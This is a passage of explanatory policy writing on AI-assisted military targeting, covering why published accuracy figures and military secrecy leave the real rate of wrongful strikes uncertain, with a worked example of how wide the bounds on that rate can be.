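Armed forces have used these weapons despite their weak recognition. They have given the machine a narrow task, such as matching a signal or following a patch of pixels, and left the harder judgements to people. The published figures aren't enough to establish whether the results are reliable enough to be lawful, because they don't measure how many attacks hit something that nobody should have attacked. Maven's scores measure how often it finds a tank, and the Ukrainian figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose.

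Armies have good reason to keep error rates secret, since an enemy who learned that a weapon fails in snow would attack when it snows. But secrecy also hides errors from everyone else. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. If a drone destroys a family's car, outsiders may not be able to tell whether software or a pilot chose it.

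The armies themselves may not know their error rates precisely. An exploding drone destroys its own camera, and the wreckage often lies behind enemy lines. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and can check 700 of them, of which ten hit the wrong target. The error rate among the checked strikes is 1.4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all 300 unchecked strikes were correct, to 31%, if all of them were wrong.
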